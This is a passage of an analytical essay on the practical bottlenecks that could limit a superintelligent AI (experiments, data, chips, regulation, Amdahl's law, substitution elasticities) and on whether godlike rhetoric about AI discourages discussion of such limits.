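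The human brain is the best evidence that physics permits much more than people have yet built. Genewein and colleagues define an ASI as a system that would reliably do better on a problem than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on it for ten years, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time. The brains of 10,000 experts use about 200 kilowatts, roughly the power of 290 H100s. That much intelligence is therefore physically possible on the electricity supply of a small data centre, even if nobody knows how to build it in silicon. Physics also permits faster signals than those in nerves, which travel at about 100 metres a second at most. Light is about three million times faster.

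Physics thus rules out a literal god, since no machine can have infinite power, foresee everything or be everywhere as a single mind. An ASI as Genewein and colleagues define it needs none of those things, so pointing out that limits exist is not enough to answer a forecast of superintelligence. A sceptic has to name a limit that would stop AI near human level, or at least slow it down, and the likelier candidates are practical ones such as slow experiments, scarce chips and regulation. Forecasters likewise have to explain how an ASI could achieve each feat they promise. Genewein and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell from the known limits whether an ASI could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate of 1750.

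## Bottlenecks that slow the effects of intelligence

Kevin Kelly objected to "thinkism" because cells take time to divide, however clever the biologist is. Such a limit is much weaker than the speed of light, because somebody may find a way round it, but it can matter more to a forecast. If an ASI needed thirty years of experiments to cure Alzheimer's disease, a forecast of a cure within five would be wrong, even though physics allowed one that soon.

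Amodei, who heads an AI company, gives one of the fullest accounts of such limits in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay about what AI could achieve if all goes well. He imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He doesn't think it would transform the world in seconds or days, because it would still have to build hardware and run experiments. He also rejects the opposite view, that a shortage of data and the slowness of society would let it add very little.

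### What intelligence needs from the world

The marginal return to an input is the extra output from adding more of it while everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring another pilot. Amodei suggests treating intelligence as an input of this kind and asking how much, and how soon, being smarter would help with each task. He names five things that can limit what an intelligent system achieves.

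One bottleneck is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, people take time to reply, and experiments often have to run in sequence because each depends on the result of the last. Ten month-long experiments run in sequence take ten months, even if the scientist needs only a second between them to decide what to do next. Another bottleneck is a shortage of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few collider results to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by building a bigger collider sooner.

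Some systems, such as the weather, are also too complex to predict. Amodei suspects that economies are a bit like this, so people would still have to run them mostly through many local decisions. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson put the opposite case to him, that companies such as Walmart and Uber may already understand consumers better than any decentralised process could. Amodei also lists the laws of physics, which he treats as absolute.

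The remaining factor is people, with their laws, habits and governments. Amodei's examples are nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts, which all work but have had much less effect than they could have because of regulation or misplaced fear. These constraints slow only an AI that respects them. Amodei assumes an AI that wouldn't want to break laws or harm people, and treats any other kind as a question of risk. Human constraints therefore give more reason to doubt the promises about AI than the warnings, since a company has to wait for regulators to approve a new drug but an AI making a poison would ignore them.

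Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen. Scientists might, for example, use AI to develop cell cultures that replace animal experiments, or to improve the clinical trial system. At first, the limits would greatly reduce what intelligence could achieve, but their effect would shrink as AI was used to work around them.

He applies the same reasoning to AI that improves itself, though only in a footnote. He thinks AI will probably help to build more powerful AI and will keep getting smarter quickly. But he expects the extra intelligence to make less difference than people imagine, because other things will be in short supply. On this view, an intelligence explosion could happen while hospitals changed little for several years.

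Amodei makes this major claim in a footnote. A system far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner might find ways around bottlenecks that the prize winner would miss, but nobody has been able to test this. Amodei also says that his forecast is probably close to the fastest change society could absorb without extreme turbulence, so it is hard to tell how much of his caution comes from limits on what AI could do and how much from limits on what people would tolerate.

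### How much a slow step costs

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 90 of them spent thinking and 10 waiting for an experiment. An AI that thinks 100 times faster cuts the 90 days to 0.9, so the project takes 10.9 days, about 9 times faster than before. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would still take 10 days, so it can never be more than 10 times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the point in 1967 about adding processors to a computer.

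Once the thinking is that fast, speeding it up further barely helps. An AI a million times faster than a person would save less than one more day, whereas halving the experiment's length would save five days and make the whole project 17 times faster than it was originally.

The example assumes that the project always needs the same experiment. Often people can use more of one input and less of another, as when an engineer calculates whether a bridge will stand instead of building a model and loading it with weights. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mixture of inputs will produce. A simple one for intelligence, I, and physical input, P, is

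Y = (½I^ρ + ½P^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is output and ρ (the Greek letter rho) measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. When I and P are both 1, output is also 1. The table gives the result of raising intelligence while the physical input stays at 1. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), is the more usual way to express ρ. If it is 0.6 and intelligence becomes 10% cheaper relative to physical input, producers raise the ratio of intelligence to physical input by only about 6%.

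| ρ | Elasticity | Output when I = 100 | Output when I = 10,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.67 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 | 30 | 2,550 | None |

When ρ is below zero, economists call the inputs complements. Production requires both, and output stops rising once intelligence is plentiful. When ρ is above zero, the inputs are substitutes, and enough intelligence can make up for a shortage of anything physical. The 100-day project involves complements, and its speed follows the same formula with ρ = −1, but with weights of 0.9 for thinking and 0.1 for the experiment instead of a half each.

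A hundredfold increase in intelligence can thus double output or multiply it by 30, depending on the value of ρ. Much of the disagreement between people who expect AI to transform the economy and people who expect modest gains is about this value.

### The case for a ceiling

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) argue that ρ is probably negative. The two, one from AI research and the other from economics, wanted to move the dispute from outcomes to measurable quantities.

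They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers work that people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which covers work that requires physical presence. Surgery, classroom teaching and arguing in court count as physical, even though they take a lot of thought. The intelligence sector is still large, since 60% of workers could work from home at the height of the Covid-19 pandemic. The intelligence sector combines workers with AI, while the physical sector combines them with machines and buildings, and workers move to whichever sector pays better. A formula like the one above then combines the output of the two sectors.

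If the sectors are complements, adding AI brings output closer and closer to a ceiling that depends on the physical sector. Kording and Marinescu call this "intelligence saturation". In a school, for instance, AI could improve the teaching materials, but a teacher would still have to deliver them to a room of children. Beyond some point, better materials would hardly help.

The ceiling matters because physical things improve slowly. Kording and Marinescu cite figures showing that the price of having AI do a given task halves roughly every six months. The price of the average industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025. At the AI rate, that fivefold fall would have taken 14 months instead of 30 years. The amount of capital in use in the United States grew by 3.4% a year from 1987 to 2024.

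In the model's main simulation, wages rise as AI takes over the first intelligence tasks and then fall, because people who lose those jobs crowd into physical ones. This result depends on the amount of AI staying fixed while it takes over more tasks. When that amount doubles every six months, wages rise throughout and then level off.

Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that nobody has directly measured the elasticity between the two sectors. They use 0.6, the middle of a range of estimates for how easily American manufacturers swap machines for workers, because they liken machines to physical input and workers to intelligence. The comparison is loose, since factory workers do physical work as well as thinking. The estimate also describes how factories respond to ordinary changes in costs, and it may not hold when one input becomes a thousand times more plentiful.

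Even if 0.6 is right, the ceiling may be high. With equal weights, it is 2.8 times the starting output, which an economy growing at 2% a year would reach in about 50 years. If the physical input had a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the ceiling would be about 6 times the starting output, or about 90 years of growth at the same rate. An economy that reached either ceiling within a decade would have changed about as fast as forecasters of rapid transformative AI expect. Intelligence saturation is therefore a good argument against unlimited growth, but a weaker one against a period of very fast growth.

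The ceiling is also fixed only as long as the physical input, P, is fixed. If AI designed better robots and those robots built more factories, P would grow and the ceiling would rise. Kording and Marinescu accept that technology might gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones. They say that anyone who expects AI to raise output and wages enormously in the long run has to assume either this shift or a high elasticity.

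Some of their evidence for falling returns to intelligence comes from comparisons between people. In one study they cite, cognitive ability fell slightly as earnings rose within the top 3% of earners. An American study of gifted children tested two future Nobel Prize winners and turned them away because their IQs were too low. These findings are good reasons not to choose a chief executive by IQ test, but they are weak evidence about a machine far outside the human range because they only compare people with each other.

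Their evidence from science is stronger because it covers research as a whole. The number of researchers has grown for decades, but the progress each one produces has fallen by 8–10% a year across all fields, even though their computers kept improving. Adding more minds like those of today's researchers therefore brings less and less progress. Cleverer minds might do better, but anyone who expects this needs to explain why.

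Kording and Marinescu also note that generative AI had raised productivity only a little by the time they wrote. A study of Danish workers found that chatbots saved users about 3% of their time, and an American survey from late 2024 found 5.4%. Both studies covered chatbots that could not have done a day's programming alone, so they are poor evidence about the agents of 2026.

### Ways round a bottleneck

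An AI that couldn't make an experiment run faster might still save time by simulating the result, running many experiments at once or having robots work through the night. Drug development is a hard test of these methods because a drug has to pass through laboratory work, animal tests and usually three phases of human trials before regulators decide whether to approve it.

Suppose all this takes twelve years, five in the laboratory and seven in trials and review. An AI that did the laboratory work 100 times faster would cut the total to just over seven years, making the whole process only 1.7 times faster. To do much better, it would have to shorten the trials.

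Simulation has already replaced some laboratory work. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists used to spend months or years working out. But AlphaFold learned from a large public collection of shapes that biologists had already measured. Nobody has a similar record of what thousands of new drugs do to people over many years, and collecting one would require the trials that simulation was supposed to replace. Amodei hopes for better cell and animal models of human disease. These would reduce the number of failed trials, but trials would still be necessary.

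Robots can speed up laboratory work, where samples often sit until someone is free to handle them, but they can't make cells divide faster. Running experiments in parallel helps more. A hundred teams of AI scientists could develop a hundred drugs in the time it takes to develop one, if they had enough laboratories and patients. Trials for a rare disease would soon run out of patients. Each drug would still take just as long to reach patients, but medicine as a whole would advance much faster.

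Amodei's forecast relies heavily on working in parallel. He thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology, and that cleverer scientists could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His best example is CRISPR, a method of editing genes. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it this way, because they lacked the idea and not because experiments were slow. He concludes that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, but is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

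Amodei also argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and only a huge trial can distinguish so small a benefit from chance. He is right about trial size, because the number of patients needed falls with the square of the size of the effect. A drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. If a very good drug took a year from start to finish, developers could try several times within his 5-to-10-year timeline.

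But the vaccines were a favourable case, because the virus was infecting so many people that trials could compare vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers within months. When a disease worsens over ten years, researchers have far fewer outcomes to compare after the first year, however good the drug is. Ageing is the extreme example. Amodei thinks AI might double the human lifespan in 5 to 10 years, but he admits that people might not know by then whether it had. To find out sooner, researchers would need a measurement that changed quickly and had been shown to predict lifespan reliably.

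In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (September 2026), Insilico Medicine announced a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs that it found with AI. The company calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, so patients would have to wait until 2029 or 2030 to get the drug. Finding it faster would not have shortened the trial. One drug can't refute Amodei, since he was writing about much more capable AI and much more effective drugs, but for now an AI-designed drug still spends years in trials like any other.

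AI could still help a great deal without shortening any trial. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If AI chose candidates well enough for five in ten to succeed, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs.

### AI research on itself

AI research, where an intelligence explosion would begin, ought to have fewer bottlenecks than medicine because most of it happens on computers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, gives the most detailed figures. It estimates that, without human help, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

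AI agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, they succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that OpenAI said humans were still central to AI development.

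By Amdahl's law, if agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the remaining 54% at their usual speed, research would go about 1.9 times as fast. The true figure is probably lower, because the 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and somebody has to check the results and redo the failures. The improvement since March is also uncertain. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents to do.

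OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, the first answer means that three people with agents can do the work of five without them, or about 1.7 times as much each. Researchers were less willing to give up computing power, which suggests that it is the scarcer input, as one would expect if experiments on large models now slow them down more than a shortage of staff does. But the question was hypothetical, and people are not very good at estimating how they would manage without a tool they use all day.

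The number of hours that agents work is less informative. OpenAI had earlier reported 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in its research organisation. Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this figure measures how long the agents ran, not how many discoveries or successful experiments resulted.

Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that it had looked for an overall speed-up and found no significant one. That month it also published *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on a new model. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that AI was writing most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend,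 which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and more investment by the company.

A month later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more excited. In an interview released on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), he did not claim that the process runs by itself.

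His remark is hard, though not impossible, to reconcile with the October assessment. He counts any help that AI gives with designing, training or debugging a new model as recursive self-improvement, and AI can give a lot of that help while people or computing power still limit the overall pace. He was also explaining why Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, and a company can release several versions of a model quickly without its best model improving any faster. A steady index is better evidence than an interview about the company's own products, though the interview may reflect progress made after the October figures.

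Google DeepMind's index held steady, whereas METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. The difference between the companies may be real, or it may arise because Google DeepMind and METR measured different things. A doubling would be a remarkable change for a research laboratory, but far short of an intelligence explosion.

### Untested ideas, unused software and scarce chips

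When one stage of a project speeds up and the next doesn't, work should pile up between them. This seems to be happening in science. Codreanu and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026). On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages, such as testing and checking.

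The scientists were estimating their own savings, which people often misjudge. Their answers about backlogs are better evidence, because a scientist who wanted to exaggerate AI's benefits would have no obvious reason to report a longer queue. A longer queue also has an advantage, because a laboratory that can test ten ideas a year will do better choosing them from a hundred than from twenty, if it can tell which are promising.

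The gap between effort and results is clearer in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Releases could lag this much if writing code were 36% of the work of releasing a program. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what breaks. If programmers wrote code 2.8 times as fast and everything else took as long as before, they would release programs 1.3 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, they would release programs only about 1.6 times as fast.

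Other explanations are possible. AI may write longer code for the same job, in which case the rise in activity overstates how much faster programmers are working. Releases may also catch up, since a large program can take more than a year to finish. But faster programming wouldn't by itself produce more downloads, because people have limited time to try new software.

The bottlenecks above arise after an AI has produced its output, but the shortage of memory chips limits the computing needed to produce it. Kording and Marinescu treat AI as an input that grows at the speed of computer science while physical equipment grows slowly, but AI runs on physical equipment too. Data centres have bought so much memory that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available capacity, according to figures from the market researcher IDC reported by Android Authority in *New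 report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026).

So far, AI companies have mostly shifted this bottleneck onto other buyers by outbidding them. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 than in 2025, and shipments of phones and computers to fall by about 14%. High prices give chip makers a reason to expand, but a new factory takes years to build and equip, and IDC expects shipments to fall again in 2027.

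## Whether godlike language discourages talk of limits

Scientists and economists can name plenty of things that would hold back an ASI. Critics of the godlike picture complain that people who expect one seldom mention them, and they blame the picture itself, since nobody asks a god where it gets its electricity. Their complaint amounts to an argument in four steps:

1. Influential people picture ASI as godlike.
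2. A godlike being has no limits worth analysing.
3. So people dismiss the limits of ASI or leave them unstudied.
4. So forecasts and policies go wrong.

The claim that godlike language discourages talk of limits is about cause and effect, so it is hard to prove with quotations. A company might both use grand language and ignore the limits because it wants to raise money, in which case changing the language would not make it discuss the limits.

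### Grand promises and their conditions

Some influential people describe future AI in almost godlike terms, and *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) quotes several of them. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, foresees AGI curing terrible diseases and finding new sources of energy, after which people might colonise the galaxy. Sam Altman expects that with abundant intelligence and energy "we can theoretically have anything else".

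Both men attach conditions. Hassabis says "if that all happens", and Altman adds good governance in brackets and lists energy separately from intelligence. So even in his most sweeping sentence, Altman includes two things, governance and energy, that a clever machine could not supply just by thinking.

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, explains how such promises could crowd out other scientific work. If AGI can learn and do everything, then building it is the only scientific problem that matters, because it will solve the rest. The reasoning is valid, but it depends on AGI being able to do everything. If AGI could do only many things, and only after some years of experiments, other scientists would have good reason to carry on working.

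Thinking of something as a god also probably doesn't stop people from analysing it. Theologians have argued for centuries about what God cannot do. Thomas Aquinas, for example, held that God could not undo the past. In his essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), James O'Sullivan likens early writing on superintelligence to medieval theology, "brilliant and intricate" but disconnected from real AI systems. He complains that these writers analysed the wrong things, such as the goals of imaginary machines, but grants that their work later helped more practical discussions of control.

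Godlike language may misdirect talk of limits more than discourage it. The language has prompted some of the work on limits. Heninger and Johnson wrote about chaos to show that a superintelligence would not be omniscient, and Dan Roberts calculated when a pile of chips would become a black hole because he thought people were treating AI as magic. But the idea of an all-powerful machine leads people to respond with arguments about infinity, which matter less to most forecasts than the length of a drug trial or the supply of memory chips.

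### Treating AI as sacred

The economist Robin Hanson offers a psychological reason why people might avoid talking about limits. In a 2022 post, *AGI Is Sacred*, he argues that people idealise whatever they hold sacred, imagining it with less decay, mess and internal conflict than ordinary things. They prefer to understand it by intuition, and they dislike measuring it or putting a price on it. His main example is God. By his account, Christians and Jews went far beyond a record of powerful and benevolent acts and came to see God as perfect in every way.

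He thinks that people who discuss the risks of AI have done something similar. He expects competing organisations to build many specialised systems, which will improve at fairly steady rates and then become obsolete. In his account, people who discuss AGI instead imagine a single ideal mind with 13 extreme features. For example, they assume that an AGI would stay effective for ever, although large programs tend to "rot", becoming harder to change with each modification until somebody has to start again. They also assume that its parts would never work against each other, that it could change itself without limit, and that it could talk almost anybody into almost anything, even people who distrusted it and had AI advisers of their own.

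The list is useful whether or not Hanson is right about its cause, because it includes practical limits beyond those set by physics. Anyone who predicts that one system will run the world for a century should explain how its software would avoid rot. An AI might avoid it by rewriting all its software with little effort, but that would be an argument about how much effort rewriting takes.

Hanson's explanation is less convincing than his list of assumptions. Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows everything about a cipher except the key because they want the cipher to withstand the worst case, not because they revere attackers. A safety researcher who assumes that an AI has unlimited powers of persuasion may have the same reason. The assumption becomes a mistake only when the researcher treats the worst case as the likely one. Hanson doesn't distinguish planning for the worst case from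 expecting it, or say how many people hold the assumptions he lists.

Part of Hanson's own account of the sacred also counts against him, because people constantly measure AI and pay for it by the word. The AI Now Institute reports that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits, and people do not usually define sacred things by profit. Hanson could reply that people measure current AI but idealise the AI they expect. That is possible, but forecasters such as Daniel Kokotajlo also attach numbers to the AI they expect.

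### Definition as a shield

A simpler explanation is that the definition of AGI lets its promoters avoid the question of limits. The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". When critics point to a persistent flaw in today's models, promoters can answer that AGI will by definition be a new kind of system without the flaw. The institute observes that earlier promoters of technical fixes for social problems at least had to show how the technology would work.

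Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. According to the institute, he dismissed AI's harm to the climate by saying that humans are not set up to coordinate on climate change. He reportedly concluded that the world should build more data centres, because AGI has the best long-term chance of solving the problem. O'Sullivan expects anyone who raises environmental limits to get the same reply.

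The definition of superintelligence doesn't imply that such a system would solve climate change. It could be better than every human at working on the problem and still fail, just as the best doctor in the world loses patients. According to Schmidt, the obstacle is coordination, and people would still have to coordinate to carry out a machine's plan. His best reply would be that an ASI might invent energy so cheap that everyone would switch to it without an agreement.

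Schmidt's view could still be a reasonable bet. Suppose that extra data centres add 1% to the world's emissions for ten years, which adds up to a tenth of one year's emissions. Suppose also that an ASI would then cut emissions by 20% for ten years, which would save two years' worth. On average, the extra data centres would reduce emissions if they raised the chance of getting such an ASI by more than five percentage points. But the 20% figure depends on how fast people can build power stations and how long governments take to approve them. To defend the bet, Schmidt would have to study these limits, which he seems to dismiss.

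Doubters also argue from definitions. One reader of Cal Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* used theorems about what computers cannot decide to argue that there can be no superintelligence that never makes a mistake and never needs human help. That is probably true, but researchers' definitions of ASI allow for mistakes.

Lindsay comes close to the same error. In November 2025 he put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero, mainly because computers don't "give a damn", a phrase he takes from the philosopher John Haugeland. Indifference may well disqualify a machine from commanding an army, which is Lindsay's subject, but it did not stop Claude from helping Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis a year later.

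Lindsay makes a better point about vagueness. In logic, a contradiction implies every statement, and he suspects that stories about AGI can likewise be used to support any conclusion. He quotes a book by Henry Kissinger, Schmidt and others that describes AI as both a key source of order and a destabilising force. Both descriptions could be true, just as nuclear weapons made the great powers more cautious and the world more dangerous. But nobody can look for the limits of a machine if its promoters say it could bring about any outcome.

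### Inevitability

O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, gives more importance to the belief that superintelligence is inevitable, which he calls manufactured. Executives speak of AGI as though it were a force of nature, journalists present each new model as a step towards it, and investors and researchers then join in because AGI seems near. He writes that once people accept that AGI is inevitable, they stop asking whether anyone should build it.

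O'Sullivan also objects to the dates. Since the mid-twentieth century, researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades. He thinks the gap persists because it is short enough to justify investment now and long enough that researchers won't soon be held to account. This explanation fits many older predictions but fits current ones badly, because the gap has been closing. Shane Legg gave an even chance of AGI by 2028, which was 17 years away when he made the prediction and is now two years away.

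Some people in the industry do talk as O'Sullivan describes. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay about the dangers of AI, Amodei says that humanity is entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". But he also says that AI may not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagines, and that the trend behind his forecast is not certain to continue.

People who believe something is inevitable can still study what might slow it down. Everyone expects to die, but actuaries still estimate how long people will live. A forecaster who is sure that ASI will arrive eventually still needs to know about chips, electricity and experiments to say whether it will take three years or thirty. O'Sullivan's argument therefore works better for whether to build ASI than for what ASI could do.

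He says himself that people in the industry now treat computing power as a resource like oil or grain, to stockpile and control. He criticises this because it concentrates power among data centre owners. But people who hoard computing power plainly believe that AI depends on something scarce.

### Impatience with critics

Newport, a computer scientist and writer, thinks that believers in superintelligence avoid hard questions and get annoyed when asked them. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he discusses the journalist Ezra Klein's interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky about Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Newport was astonished that Yudkowsky never explained how anybody would build a superintelligence, and compares this to a talk on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus by a speaker who cannot say how to clone one.

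Newport says that Yudkowsky and others spent years asking what would happen if somebody built a rogue AI, then began asking after ChatGPT came out what would happen when somebody did, without first arguing that anybody would. In his view, they now take the arrival of superintelligence as "an article of faith". As evidence of impatience, Newport cites Yudkowsky's reply when Klein mentioned critics who think progress is stalling. Yudkowsky said he had had to tell "these Johnny-come-lately kids to get off my lawn", which Newport took to mean that only the original believers could join the discussion.

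A safety researcher who commented on the essay read the remark differently. On his reading, the joke was still rude but contained an argument. Many newcomers, he said, know only large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and assume that if these cannot reach superintelligence then nothing can. Yudkowsky has followed the field long enough to expect researchers to try something else. The researcher himself doubts that language models will reach superintelligence, so he had no need to defend them.

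He also answered the point about the Tyrannosaurus, arguing that a talk on fences would be sensible if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning one and the sceptics among them expected it to take 15 years instead of five. To explain how a superintelligence could exist, he pointed to the human brain, which runs on some method that engineers could in principle copy and speed up. Newport had asked for a case that superintelligence is possible, and this is one, although it gives no date.

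Yudkowsky has his own reason for not explaining how a superintelligence would defeat humanity. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he observed that he could not predict the chess champion Garry Kasparov's moves but could confidently predict that Kasparov would beat a weaker player. By this reasoning, a critic who demands the exact method is asking the weaker player to find the stronger player's moves. The usual chess rating formula also predicts results without predicting moves. It gives a player rated d points above an opponent an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points a game, which is 0.99 for a lead of 800 points.

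The argument is a good answer to people who think a danger isn't real until somebody describes it in detail. It doesn't justify dismissing limits, although it sounds as if it does because a cleverer mind might find a way round any obstacle a critic names. Kasparov still had to obey the rules of chess. He would have lost to a decent club player if he had started without his queen and both rooks, and he could have done no better than draw at noughts and crosses against a careful child. If a coin toss decides half the rounds of a game, even a perfect player wins only 75% of them on average.

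Whether humanity should expect to lose to ASI therefore depends on how much the outcome depends on intelligence and on what each side starts with. Yudkowsky has to answer both questions, and both are about limits. His argument requires only that ASI have a large enough advantage, not that it be unlimited, but he cannot show that it would have one by pointing to chess.

### People who expect ASI and study its limits

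Newport calls talk of AI improving itself a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details. But some of the most detailed work on limits comes from people who think transformative AI may come soon. Forethought, which takes an intelligence explosion seriously, estimated how far software, chips and energy could take AI. Google DeepMind, which is trying to build AGI, published a long list of bounds on ASI. Amodei named five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve.

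Amodei repeats the point in his 2026 essay, where he has good reason to make AI sound powerful. In defining powerful AI, he says that the response time of the physical world may limit it. He thinks AI more capable than everyone could be one to two years away, but that many of its effects on society may take a few years longer. He therefore allows up to five years for it to disrupt half of entry-level office jobs.

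These examples show that some people who expect ASI study limits, but not that such people study them enough. A search for writing about limits will find the researchers who write about them, while thousands of other people in the industry may never think about the subject.

Hanson, O'Sullivan, Newport and the AI Now Institute all argue from examples, and neither side offers the count needed to settle the question. A researcher could take a large sample of forecasts and check whether those that use godlike language mention energy, experiments or regulation less often than the others. It would still be hard to tell whether the language caused any difference, because chief executives might be prone both to talk grandly and to skip the details.

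An experiment would better test whether godlike language discourages talk of limits. Half the participants would read a forecast that called ASI godlike, and half would read the same forecast without the word. Both groups would then list whatever might delay ASI. Jackson and colleagues ran a roughly similar experiment on AI and the laws of nature, but the paragraphs they gave participants did not call AI godlike, and they did not ask about limits.

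### Forecasts and policies

If godlike language led people to overlook limits, the people who use it would tend to make forecasts that are too optimistic. The evidence for this is slight. In Benjamin Todd's comparison of forecasts about the next year or two, the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and many of the forecasts concerned test scores, which few bottlenecks affect. The deadlines for the grander promises, such as defeating most diseases within five to ten years, have not passed.

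Evidence about policy is weaker. The AI Now Institute cites the Strategic Computing Initiative as a warning. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on this program in the 1980s to advance AI in general, and it failed even by its own standards. Nobody had to describe the machines as gods to produce this expensive failure, because the administration's desire for new military abilities and fear of Japanese competition were enough.

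O'Sullivan thinks attention to superintelligence has already distorted regulation. His American example is an executive order that put its firmest obligations on models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, almost a year before the essay appeared. But the order also regulated AI through computing, a physical input that officials could measure.

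The same is true of export controls on chips, which Amodei strongly supports. He wants to deny autocracies chips and chip-making machines to give democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully. He thinks this would gain a few years at most, since those countries would eventually build their own chips. The AI Now Institute regards export controls as a product of the belief that AI is all-powerful. But the controls would be pointless if AI could do without hardware, so people can exaggerate AI's power and still base a policy on its main bottleneck.

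### Calling opponents religious

The religious comparison can also end a discussion when sceptics use it. By calling a forecast a creed, they can dismiss it without finding a mistake in it or naming the limit that would stop AI.

In the 2026 essay, Amodei himself warns readers against "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that doom is inevitable and, more generally, thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way". He says that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and calling for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this led to a backlash. He adds in a footnote that prophecies of salvation are unhelpful for basically the same reasons as prophecies of doom.

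In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called Amodei's use of "quasi-religious" an ad hominem attack. He thinks Amodei uses the term to lower the standing of anyone much more worried than Amodei is, and to avoid the same accusation himself. Mowshowitz blames the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by people with money and power at stake. He adds that plain statements about powerful AI are bound to sound like science fiction, and that Amodei opens his own essay with a scene from a science-fiction film.

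Amodei doesn't name the people he has in mind, which makes it hard for them to answer. A reader may conclude that anyone who thinks catastrophe is likely belongs to the group, although people can reach the same high estimate with or without careful reasoning. How soon someone expects powerful AI doesn't show whether their thinking is sober or religious either. Mowshowitz, who is more worried than Amodei, gave it less than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, while Amodei thought it could be one or two years away.

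Amodei goes on to argue that the pessimists mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof, and that they assume an AI would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, replies that an AI that wanted a hundred different things would be as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips, and that writers use one goal because it is easier to explain. This exchange is about how AI would behave, and neither argument depends on the word "quasi-religious".

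Mowshowitz then says that the most quasi-religious statement he had seen recently came from the investor Marc Andreessen, who called AI the "Philosopher's Stone". He may be right about the phrase, but that is not evidence about whether Andreessen's forecasts are correct, just as Amodei's label is not evidence about whether the pessimists' are.

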